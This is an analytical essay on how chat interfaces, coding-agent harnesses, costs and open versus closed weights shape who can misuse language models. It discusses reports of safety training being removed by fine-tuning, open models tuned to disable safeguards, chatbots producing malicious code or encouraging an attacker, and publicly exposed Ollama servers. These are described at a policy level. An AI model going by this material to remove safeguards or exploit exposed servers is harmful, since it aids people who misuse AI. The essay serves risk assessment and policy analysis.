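# How user interfaces and technical usability affect the misuse of open and closed AI models

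## Interfaces, open and closed weights, and the skills a user needs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, including working computer code. People misuse a model when they use it to harm others or break the law, for example by writing fraudulent messages or breaking into computers. How much misuse a model makes possible depends on what it can do and who can operate it. Who can operate it depends largely on the user interface, which is the part of the software that a person sees and handles, and on the other programs between that person and the model. If only a trained engineer can start a model, few people will use it, even if its developer gives it away freely. Almost anyone who can type can use the same model through a text box on a web page.

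### What weights are, and who holds them

Language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The report puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once training ends, however, the weights are a set of files that cost almost nothing to copy.

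Running the model means doing arithmetic on those files. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* describes the steps. The software splits the user's text into tokens, which are roughly words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights. This produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

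An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else sends text to a hosted service run by the developer or a partner. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of "open-weight", which also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Without these, the weights are only a long list of numbers. Even with them, the downloader can compute probabilities but does not yet have a finished product. Many open-weight models can also be used without downloading them, through an ordinary chat page hosted by a company.

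### The layers in between

Hosting a model means running it on a computer that holds the weights in memory and does the arithmetic. The computer may be the user's own, a rented one or one in a company's data centre, though the largest models need hardware that few private individuals could afford. An application programming interface (API) lets other software send requests to a hosted model, and it suits programmers. A chat interface is a web page or app in which a person types ordinary language and reads the reply. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a model and a system. They call OpenAI's GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications.

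A harness is software around a model that gives the model tools and turns a stated goal into a series of actions, such as opening a file, changing it and checking the result. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a harness that writes and runs code on a user's instructions. Writers use these terms loosely. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, reserves "agent" for the decision-making loop that the model drives and "harness" for the software around it, but says he uses the two more or less interchangeably. Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer whom the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post (Willison (2026)), divides Codex into a model, a harness and "surfaces", which are the ways a person interacts with the other two.

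Bonamy and Choi (2026) explain in *Codex as a platform* that one harness powers the Codex app, the command-line version and the extension for code editors. A command line is a window that accepts only typed commands, so these interfaces require quite different amounts of computer experience even though they share the same harness.

Harnesses also change how well a model performs. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Bonamy and Choi report that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, without any retraining, when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the record of the session. The software around a model may therefore increase both the number of people who can use it and what each of them can do with it.

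Developers can build safeguards against misuse into the model or into the service that hosts it. Training can make the model refuse certain requests. The host can filter inputs and outputs, monitor use and close accounts, but these measures do not apply to someone who runs downloaded weights at home.

### One small task, three routes

Suppose the organiser of a village choir wants a web page with the dates of the next concerts.

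Bare weights, the form in which researchers handled models before chat interfaces spread, require the most skill to use. A user who wants to make a web page with them has to choose a model that fits on her computer, install a programming language and the right libraries, load the weights and the tokenizer, and write or borrow the program that repeats the prediction step. A model that has had only the first stage of training continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so a request for a web page may produce more requests. She gets further by typing the opening lines of a page's code and letting the model continue, so she must already know what such code looks like. She then has to save the output as a file that a browser can open, look for mistakes and upload the result. However, many open-weight models now come in versions trained for dialogue, and packaged programs handle much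 of the installation.

To use a plain chat interface, she opens a web page, makes an account and describes what she wants. The reply contains the code and probably some advice on what to do with it. She then has to copy the code into a file, save it with the right extension, open it, and go back to the chat to describe whatever looks wrong. She can do this without knowing how to program, but she needs to be comfortable working with files.

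A coding agent also takes over the files. She installs an app, signs in and states the goal. The harness then creates the page, opens it, acts on any error message and asks for her permission where the settings require it. She may never look at the code. She still has to supply the concert dates and judge whether the page is what the choir wanted, and she must pay if she wants it to have its own web address.

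An interface can even remove the need to type a request. Bonamy and Choi built a sample application called Relay, a dashboard for a fictional shipping business with Codex built in. The user selects a delayed shipment and clicks a button labelled "Compare recovery". The application supplies the background, the agent fetches current data and sets out the options, and a person must approve any rebooking.

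### Four things that pass for skill

The skill the choir organiser needed was made up of four requirements, and a better interface affects each of them very differently. Saying only that the organiser needed less and less skill would hide those differences.

Computer literacy is the ability to install, configure and operate software, as distinct from knowledge of the task. Interfaces remove most of the need for it. A chat page requires little more than opening an account and typing, and a coding agent does much of the work with files and error messages that a chat page leaves to the user.

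Users also no longer need much of the skill once required to phrase a request so that a model returns something useful, but the interface is only part of the reason. Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?* describes how OpenAI turned the prompt from text for the model to continue into a question for it to answer, by combining a chat window with extra training on dialogue. The training had begun earlier. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the company had taken prompts from its API customers, paid contractors to give feedback on them, and used the results to make the model follow a user's intent. So when a product becomes easier to use, an assessor has to ask whether the interface changed, the model changed, or both.

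Task knowledge means knowing which steps a job requires, what a good result looks like and what to do when a step fails. In misuse research, a novice is someone without training in the task under study, who may still be excellent with computers. The interface itself doesn't contain task knowledge, but the model may, and the interface then delivers it to people who could not otherwise have got it. Researchers have to test how much of it those people can use. Where a computer can check the work, a harness can replace some of the user's judgement. For example, a web page that fails to load produces an error that the software can act on. A failed laboratory experiment produces no such error, so the person at the bench has to notice the failure.

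Interfaces have little effect on a user's practical means, which are money, materials, equipment, contacts and time. A free hosted service saves the user from buying hardware, and an agent saves hours of work, but neither supplies chemicals or recruits accomplices.

Ease of use should therefore matter most for misuse that happens entirely on a computer, where technical literacy was often the main obstacle, and least for misuse where the hard part is physical. This prediction is based on the structure of the problem, and evidence could overturn it. For example, a harness that supplies enough working knowledge could matter for physical tasks too.

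### Where the concern came from

People worried about easy interfaces before ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and held back the larger versions because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. The accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was low-skilled people with limited means, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product such as a spam tool, and the highest was well-resourced groups, including state-sponsored ones.

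The team monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse of GPT-2. Those who discussed it showed little technical understanding of machine learning. A lack of skill may have been holding them back, but the evidence is thin because the team monitored only public spaces and, as it acknowledged, could not easily observe the most capable groups.

They also proposed a way to compare how misusable two models are. A key consideration was how much time and expertise a person needs to produce text of a given standard with and without a model's help. Later researchers would call the difference uplift, meaning how much better a person performs with a model than with existing means. In 2019, deploying a model still took knowledge of machine learning, but websites such as Talk to Transformer were already letting more people use them. Solaiman and colleagues expected better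 tools to narrow the gap between weak and strong attackers without closing it. They pointed to the DeepFakes app and to LOIC, a program for flooding websites with traffic, as cases where easy interfaces could let otherwise unskilled people use a technology maliciously. They thought the same could happen with language models and called the threat substantial, but could not say when it would arrive.

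Four years later, the discussion was mostly about openness. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) ranked releases on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or at most an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access in steps over a period | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
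| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 at its release |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some other components withheld | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data | BLOOM |

Towards the open end, outside researchers can examine a system more thoroughly, but the developer has less control over risks. A leak can also make a system more open than its developer intended. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman discusses ease of use only under hosted access, observing that such access varies with the interface's usability and that ChatGPT's design let in a broader range of people while raising concern about misuse. Openness and ease of use are different scales. ChatGPT is nearer the closed end than BLOOM, yet a beginner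 could use ChatGPT within a minute and could do nothing with BLOOM's files.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The company's president reported a million within five days. Murati told a16z that ChatGPT and the API were fundamentally the same technology, apart perhaps from some extra training on human feedback, but that the public's reaction was "totally different". The launch is about as close as the field has to a natural experiment on interfaces, though not a clean one, because the dialogue training and the chat window reached the public together.

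The gap between the numbers of chat users and developers has since widened. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, recorded OpenAI's own figures for both groups. In 2023 it had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users and 2 million weekly developers. By October 2025 it had over 800 million weekly users, and 4 million developers had built with its technology. The ratio rose from 50 chat users per developer to about 200, although these figures leave out the developers' own customers, who also use the models. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed a billion active users, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users by late September.

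Agents have fewer users, but their number is growing faster. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI counted over 2 million weekly users of Codex. In September it counted over 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, according to the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026)). Because the second count includes ChatGPT Work, Codex alone must have grown by less than the difference between the two counts.

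Almost all of these people are doing nothing wrong, and we can't tell from head counts how many of the rest would have failed without a chat window. Criminals do seem to value convenience. A press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions underground marketplaces that sell pre-packaged AI tools, which lower the skill an attack requires. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes the general claim that user interfaces can make both open-weight and closed-weight models accessible to malicious people with low computer literacy. The claim is plausible, but someone deciding whether to release a tool needs to know its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. This requires measuring how much misuse rises, if at all, when the model stays the same and only the software around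 it gets easier to use, for both open and closed weights.

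## Separating a model's availability from its ease of use

*Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, distinguishes between the availability and the accessibility of an AI system's components. A component is available to someone if the developer has released it to them, and accessible if they also have what they need to use it. BLOOM, for example, was available to everyone, but few people had what they needed to use it.

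The paper divides accessibility into three axes. Resourcing covers whether a person can get computers big enough to hold the model, and how much it costs to run or adapt. Technical usability covers the software features and skills that determine whether they can operate it. Utility covers whether the model's abilities suit their needs, such as which languages it handles and how long a text it can read or write. For each axis, the paper lists variables for components such as the weights, code and training data, and gives a benefit and a risk for nearly every variable.

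Resourcing and utility also affect misuse. High running costs discourage people who want to produce propaganda in bulk, but also university laboratories. When a model gets better at a less common language, attackers who speak it benefit along with its other speakers, often in places where companies spend little on monitoring. For people with low computer literacy, however, technical usability matters most.

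### Seven usability variables

The first variable is the end-user interface. A good one lets people without technical training complete technical tasks and helps them learn how to get results. Some interfaces do the same for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The risk is that malicious people with little technical ability get the same help. Solaiman and colleagues cite press reports that people consulted chatbots about terrorist attacks, that early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard produced malicious code, and that users of deepfake apps, some of them minors, made sexual images of people without consent. These reports show that people misuse easy tools, but not that the same people would have failed with harder ones. One of the two terrorism reports is about a chatbot that encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen, which is a different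 problem from technical help.

An interface may also place a hidden content filter between the user and the model. Someone who tests a model only through its chat page is therefore testing the whole product and may misjudge what the model can do without the filter.

An API makes it easier for programmers to build on a model, and it lets the provider monitor requests, limit their rate and block a user at any time. The paper cites a ChatGPT-powered sentry gun that went viral before OpenAI shut it down. APIs also carry risks. Access keys can be stolen, sensitive inputs can leak, attackers can extract information about the model, and monitoring could become surveillance.

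Fine-tuning lets users tailor a model to their own work. It can also override the model's safety training, sometimes when the user intended no harm. The same is true of closed-weight models whose developers offer fine-tuning as a service.

Personal eligibility rules limit access by age, country or region. They can keep minors away from unsuitable content and reduce misuse in particular places, and user accounts help with monitoring. But checking eligibility requires collecting personal data, and blocking a region denies access to everyone in it.

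Tools that help people use models include courses, code libraries and programs such as Ollama, which helps people run models on their own computers. These tools help small companies and researchers with few resources catch up, but malicious people can use them just as freely.

Technical skill is an unusual entry because its benefit comes from keeping people out. The benefit, according to the paper, is that lay attackers must learn more before they can carry out sophisticated attacks. The risks are that the same requirement excludes people who would use the model well, and that teaching materials help attackers learn.

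The last variable is latency, the delay between a request and the reply. Running a model locally can shorten this delay and make the model more pleasant to use, but a fast model also lets a malicious user produce a larger volume of harmful material.

### Four models in early 2025

Solaiman and colleagues then compared two open-weight and two closed-weight models, chosen from the top of a Stanford University leaderboard as of early 2025.

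| | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | DeepSeek v3 (open) | GPT-4 (closed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Developer, third party | Developer, third party | Developer | Developer |
| API | Third party | Developer, third party | Developer, third party | Developer, third party |
| Fine-tuning possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Customised | Customised | Customised | Customised |

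Beginners could find a chat page for any of the four models, so they could tell almost nothing about how hard a model would be to use from whether its weights were open. This is good evidence against treating "open" as a synonym for "easy to misuse".

The only consistent difference between the table's open and closed columns is that third parties offered interfaces to the open models. This matters because whoever runs an interface decides what to filter and whom to ban. The "Yes" in the fine-tuning row also covers two different situations. Someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights needs hardware and skill, but can do it without anyone knowing. With a hosted service, the provider supplies the hardware and can refuse the job.

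The usability table has no row for four of the seven variables: eligibility, assisting tools, technical skill and latency. Of these, technical skill would be the most useful to someone assessing misuse. The table also omits the cost of the hardware needed to run the larger models at home, which was hundreds of thousands of dollars and which the paper records under resourcing.

Newer models have long since overtaken all four, and coding agents have spread. The paper mentions "agentic behavior" only as something outside its access variables. But a coding agent's harness now does much of the work that the list treats as requiring technical skill, so anyone applying the list today should add the harness.

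In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, a talk given in May 2025, Solaiman (2025) illustrated the difference by asking who in the room had used a language model through a text box and who had hosted one themselves using Python. Far fewer had hosted one, even at an event for AI specialists. Her example of misuse was the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 after working on his plans with ChatGPT. She said that the model itself was not the cause, and that ChatGPT was easier for a non-technical person to work with. The case shows that an attacker chose the convenient tool, but the talk gives no evidence on whether he needed it.

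Solaiman heads global policy at Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, so an argument that draws attention away from weights suits her employer. But her co-authors include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which has no such business.

### Rating risk by degree of access

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had already rated six kinds of risk, including malicious use and reinforcing bias, at seven levels of access. The ratings, published in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), drew on a survey, expert interviews and a working group that met over six months.

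| Level of access | Malicious use | Reinforcing bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Low | Medium-high |
| 1. Published paper only | Low | Low |
| 2. Query API: users see only the outputs | Low-medium | High |
| 3. Modular API: users also learn about some components | Medium | Medium-high |
| 4. Download after registration | Medium-high | Medium |
| 5. Download by anyone | Medium-high | Medium |
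| 6. Fully open | High | Medium |

The ratings in the malicious-use column rise because an attacker who has more of a model's parts needs less money and expertise to adapt it. To support the top rating, Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

ChatGPT belongs to level 2 in this scheme, so a chat window and an API get the same rating. Making the chat window easier to use would not change its rating in the matrix. The bias column does, however, reflect how many people use a model. Query access gets the worst rating in that column partly because a service like ChatGPT can spread its biases to millions of users, while downloadable models do better partly because few people have the resources to run them.

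The same reasoning should apply to malicious use, since a larger user base contains more malicious users. If the working group had counted users in both columns, the rise from level 2 to level 5 would probably be less steep, at least for petty crimes where a filtered chatbot provides enough help. For rare and severe harms, where one capable attacker matters more than many incompetent ones, the original slope may be about right.

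The ratings are also less firm than a grid makes them look. Brammer calls the gradient "necessarily reductive" and says that some conclusions rest on the working group's collective judgement. The method also rates a risk higher when there are unknowns. This is a defensible precaution, but it makes the ratings unsuitable as estimates of how much misuse occurs.

### What the list of variables cannot settle

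*Beyond Release* has the opposite weakness. It lists the factors that bring users in but doesn't weight them, leaving that to the priorities of deployers and policymakers. A company could correctly use the list to approve a new chat app because it can ban abusers, and a critic could just as correctly use it to oppose the app because it will reach more abusers. The list is a good check against forgetting something, but assessing a tool's marginal risk requires measurements from elsewhere.

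An analyst also has to avoid counting the same thing twice. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and fine-tuning appears both as a cost under resourcing and as an ability under usability. The overlap between variables within technical usability is a bigger problem. A new app that installs and runs a model with one click is both an interface and an assisting tool, and it also reduces the technical skill required. An analyst who scored these variables separately and added the scores would count one change as three increases in risk.

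The paper also claims that lay attackers "will be unable to conduct sophisticated attacks without upskilling", but it gives no date for this and no test for what counts as sophisticated. The claim is hard to reconcile with the statement, a page earlier, that well-designed interfaces "surpass the need for technical expertise". The two are compatible only if a sophisticated attack is one that no interface yet makes easy, which would make the claim true by definition, however much damage lay attackers do. A useful version would name a task, such as breaking into a small company's network, and say what an untrained person can do with a particular tool. The intrusions of 2026 make it possible to test such a claim.

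### The case for putting weights first

Many researchers think the availability of a model's weights matters more than its interface. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed, but it focuses on the weights. It says open-weight models "come with no undo button". People can copy the files indefinitely, and a licence does little to stop them. The paper cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

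*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that open and closed models are both vulnerable to prompts designed to produce harmful output, but users of open weights can also alter the model itself. They can easily switch off any safety tools released alongside it, and nobody can centrally monitor their use of the model. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

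This matters more because open models are not far behind closed ones. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and called techniques for reducing the risks of open weights immature. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test OpenAI ran before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about the practical know-how of biological work.

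A defender of the usability view might answer that unskilled people cannot do much with weights. Bengio and colleagues partly agree. They say many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and their concern is about highly motivated users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) similarly says that the computing power and expertise required for the largest open models concentrate the risk among well-resourced groups. Even enthusiasts struggle with the software. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, found frequent complaints about usability, and one user called installation "a usability nightmare". The general public would probably struggle more, since people who join such a forum are presumably more patient with software than most.

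This answer works for someone who downloads the original files, but much less well once somebody else has done the difficult part. One skilled person can alter a model and put it behind a simple chat page, giving every visitor an easy tool without the original safeguards. The original developer cannot shut the page down. The two concerns therefore compound each other, because open weights let a third party build an interface for people who could never have handled the weights themselves.

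Even then, the outcome depends partly on usability. A hosting platform can remove a model from its listings, as Solaiman and colleagues note. Existing copies remain, but the model becomes harder to find, which should affect the least skilled people most.

### Capacity to act

A third position is that neither openness nor the interface matters much. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, argued that the limit on harm is people's capacity to act on information, which is the same whether the model is open or closed. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs chemicals, equipment and practical know-how. Police, suppliers and internet companies can intervene at those points whichever model the person consulted.

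A group that openly favoured open release divided risks into "informational" ones, such as fraud and disinformation, and "material" ones, such as biological weapons. It made qualitative judgements about the skill and resources each requires, estimating that defrauding one person took a low to medium level of resources and large-scale fraud took a very high level.

The group conceded that nobody can roll back an open model. In a shorter version, *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) added that developers of closed models cannot always revoke access either, because hackers steal models and customers leak them. They also observed that open models lagged behind closed ones in interfaces for non-technical people. Less than a year later, both open models compared in *Beyond Release* had interfaces from their developers and from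 third parties.

The argument is strongest for material harms. It is weaker for harms that happen entirely on a computer, because a harness now carries out steps that a chatbot in early 2024 mostly left to the user. The harness therefore adds to the capacity that Eiras and colleagues treated as fixed. If capacity sets the limit, as they assume, that is a reason to look harder at interfaces and tools for both open and closed models.

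Ease of use largely determines how many people can attempt misuse, while who holds the weights largely determines whether anyone can notice and stop them. A popular closed chatbot has many users, but its provider can monitor them and close their accounts. A very large open model with no interface has few users, and no one monitors them. The worst combination is an easy-to-use program that runs a capable open model on an ordinary laptop. Because a label such as "open-weight" or "user-friendly" describes only one of these factors, it is better to assess each way people can reach a model, including who can use it and who can shut it off.

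## Tracing what each route to a model asks of the user

People reach language models in five main ways. They open a hosted chat app, use a third-party website or program that sends their requests to a model through an API, install a coding agent, run a small open-weight model on their own computer with a desktop app such as Ollama or LM Studio, or set up a large open-weight model on a server. These routes differ in what they require of the user, who can monitor use, and who can intervene.

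| Route | Account and payment | Hardware | Installation and upkeep | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat app | Usually an account; often free | Any phone or computer | None | The app's operator | The operator |
| API through someone else's front end | An account with the front end; sometimes an API key and prepaid credit | Any phone or computer | Little or none | The front end's operator; the model's host sees the requests but perhaps not who sent them | Either company |
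| Coding agent | An account with the model's host; a subscription or a charge per token | An ordinary computer | One program, plus updates and permissions | The model's host | The model's host |
| Desktop app with a small open-weight model | None | A recent laptop, or a computer with a good graphics card | One program and a download of several gigabytes | Nobody outside | Nobody, once the download is complete |
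| Self-hosted large open-weight model | None for owned machines; a cloud account for rented ones | Several data-centre processors | Skilled setup and continuing maintenance | Nobody outside; a cloud company knows that the machine is running | The cloud company, if there is one |

Some front ends to an API can look just like a chat app to the user, because the operator holds the API account and pays the bill. Others require the user to supply an API key, a long password that identifies the customer. Getting a key means opening a developer account and usually paying. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, for example, the Chinese developer deducts the cost of each request from the customer's prepaid balance. None of this is hard, but it puts off casual users and leaves a payment record.

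A coding agent runs on the user's computer, while the model usually runs elsewhere. The harness therefore sends the host the contents of files and the results of commands, along with the user's own words.

Desktop apps have removed most of the work of running a model at home by downloading the weights, loading them and supplying an interface. The user still has to choose a model that fits in the computer's memory, so *Running an open-source LLM in 2025*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, slightly overstates the ease when it says that Ollama and similar programs require "almost no knowledge of the technical details". The enthusiasts in *Open AI in the Wild* also complained about installation. Volunteers now do some of the preparation in advance. Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small groups who compress and repackage models and now influence much of what ordinary users can run.

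Running large models on private servers still takes specialist skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of 1,411 developers, of whom 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 12% reported no major difficulties. SlashData, the research firm behind the survey, notes that developers avoid these burdens by using a hosted API.

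### The price of a million tokens

Self-hosting a large model also costs far more than an individual would normally spend. Solaiman and colleagues calculated how many graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, their two open models needed in early 2025. Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100s with its weights compressed to 8 bits, and up to 12 at full precision. At about $25,000 each, these cost between $200,000 and $300,000. DeepSeek v3 needed eight of the larger H200s at about $32,000 each, or $256,000 in total. Servers, electricity and maintenance were extra.

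DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million output tokens to run the same model on its own machines. At that price, $256,000 would have bought about 233 billion tokens. A person generating a million tokens a day, roughly the length of seven or eight novels, would have needed more than 600 years to use them all. Input charges would shorten that period, but not by enough to matter to one person.

Prices in late 2026 are similar, but the models are much better. TechNode (2026) reported that in September DeepSeek priced its V4.1 Flash model at 4 yuan (about $0.60) per million output tokens, and twice that at peak hours. Other companies can download DeepSeek's weights, so they can undercut its prices. DeepSeek's list price for the July version of V4 Flash was $0.66 per million output tokens off-peak and $1.32 at peak. Doubleword, a rival host, lists the same version at $0.18 on its page *DeepSeek V4 Flash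 0731*.

The cost of hardware has moved in both directions. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, plus the extra fifth that Solaiman and colleagues allow for working memory, it would fit on three H200s, which cost $96,000 at early-2025 prices. *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑* (吕, 2026) reports that Alibaba released the weights of its largest Qwen3.8 model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, in August 2026. By the same calculation, that model would need 21 H200s, at about $670,000. Both estimates are rough, since GPU prices change and further compression would reduce the number of chips.

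Few people need to buy the chips, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. Renting makes a large model affordable for a few days' work, but the user again needs an account and has to pay a company that can switch the machine off. For most people who want a strong model cheaply, the obvious choice is still a host that can monitor them. Many pay nothing, and 吕 also reports that OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users unlimited text chat in August.

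### What runs on a home computer

Small models have improved quickly enough to weaken that incentive. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer.

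*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop (2026)* tracked the best open-weight model that would run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most expensive version on sale. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47 on the same hardware. The model that scored 47 was V4 Flash, with much of its file compressed to roughly two bits per parameter. This much compression can make a model worse, so the laptop's owner may not get the performance the score indicates. The score also isn't comparable with later ones, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its method. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, gives 46 as the score of the best open-weight model of any size in September.

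Cheaper computers can also run useful models. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) estimates that a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4 31B takes about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card or a Mac with 32 gigabytes of memory. A much smaller Gemma 4 model needs 8 to 12 gigabytes, which many ordinary laptops have. Willison found Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B excellent and a good size for a well-equipped laptop, though prone to overthinking. Meta's Muse Glimmer, at about 30 billion parameters, is more relevant to misuse than one would expect from its size, because Meta designed it for agents that plan, use tools and recover from errors on the user's own machine.

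A home user still gives up a good deal of capability. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model that runs on one GPU is 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on one server is ten points below. The largest open-weight models do better still, with an average lag behind closed models that Epoch AI put at four months since January 2026, but they are too big for a home computer.

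The gap matters more for some kinds of misuse than for others. Someone who wants a persuasive fraudulent email can make do with an older model. A beginner who wants an agent to carry out a long intrusion has more reason to use the best model available, because he can't correct the agent's mistakes.

### Separating the interface from the weights

Open-weight models already had chat pages in early 2025, and coding agents can now run on them too. When DeepSeek released the finished version of V4 Pro in August 2026, it offered the model in its phone app and web chat, through an API, and with a "one-click setup" for OpenAI's Codex (DeepSeek, 2026).

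Harnesses built for one company's models can now be used with another's. DeepSeek's API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so software written for their models can use DeepSeek's instead. Ollama publishes instructions for connecting Claude Code and Codex to the models it runs, and researchers studying penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) have run an open-weight model in Claude Code. Other tools, such as ARTEX, were designed to work with many models through one interface.

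An assessor therefore can't tell from a product's name who can monitor its users. When Claude Code uses Claude, Anthropic receives the requests and can refuse them or close the account, but requests to a model on the user's own computer never reach Anthropic. The same problem arises within Ollama. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) explains that a single command can run a model either on the user's hardware or in Ollama's cloud. The two sessions may look almost identical on screen, though only the cloud session passes through a company's computers.

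### How many people use open weights, and where

Counts of app users come mostly from China, where several of the most popular chat apps belong to developers of open-weight models. The research firm QuestMobile counted 167 million monthly users of Alibaba's Qwen app and 130 million of DeepSeek's in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026). *AI App月报* (杜 and 罗, 2026) reports that a second firm, Xsignal, counted 177 million and 139 million for July. Xsignal also counted 42 million users of Kimi, whose developer had to stop selling new subscriptions that month because it was short of computing power.

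These numbers are approximate. The two firms differ by almost 150 million on Doubao, ByteDance's market leader, though they agree fairly well on DeepSeek. Not everyone on the Qwen app was using open weights, since Alibaba had not released the weights of a top-tier "Max" model before August. DeepSeek is the clearest example, and its users return often. In September the average user opened the app 65.9 times and spent 136.7 minutes in it, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026).

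Far fewer people seem to run models themselves. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* reports the company's own count for July 2026. DeepSeek's app alone had about 15 times as many users. The comparison is uneven because Ollama's figure excludes people who use LM Studio and other local programs but includes those who use Ollama's cloud. Even if the true number of local users were several times higher, hosted apps would still have far more.

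Many developers also use open-weight models through a hosting service. Mozilla found that in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosted models, had open weights. Download counts would be a poor substitute for these figures because one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

Most people who use open-weight models probably do so through a company that could monitor them. That is reassuring about careless or impulsive misuse, but less so about planned crime, because people who expect to break the rules have a reason to choose an unmonitored route even if most users don't.

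### Local servers open to strangers

Some home and office installations are much less private than their owners think. Ollama runs as a small server that lets other programs send requests to the model. By default, a normal installation accepts requests only from the same computer. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a popular packaged version and many tutorials open it to the wider network, and that Ollama has no built-in check on who is sending requests. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet may be able to use the model for free.

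An early scan, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 such servers and warned that "with ease of use comes ease of misuse". Later totals were far higher. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a project with Censys that The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 and found 152,137 different addresses.

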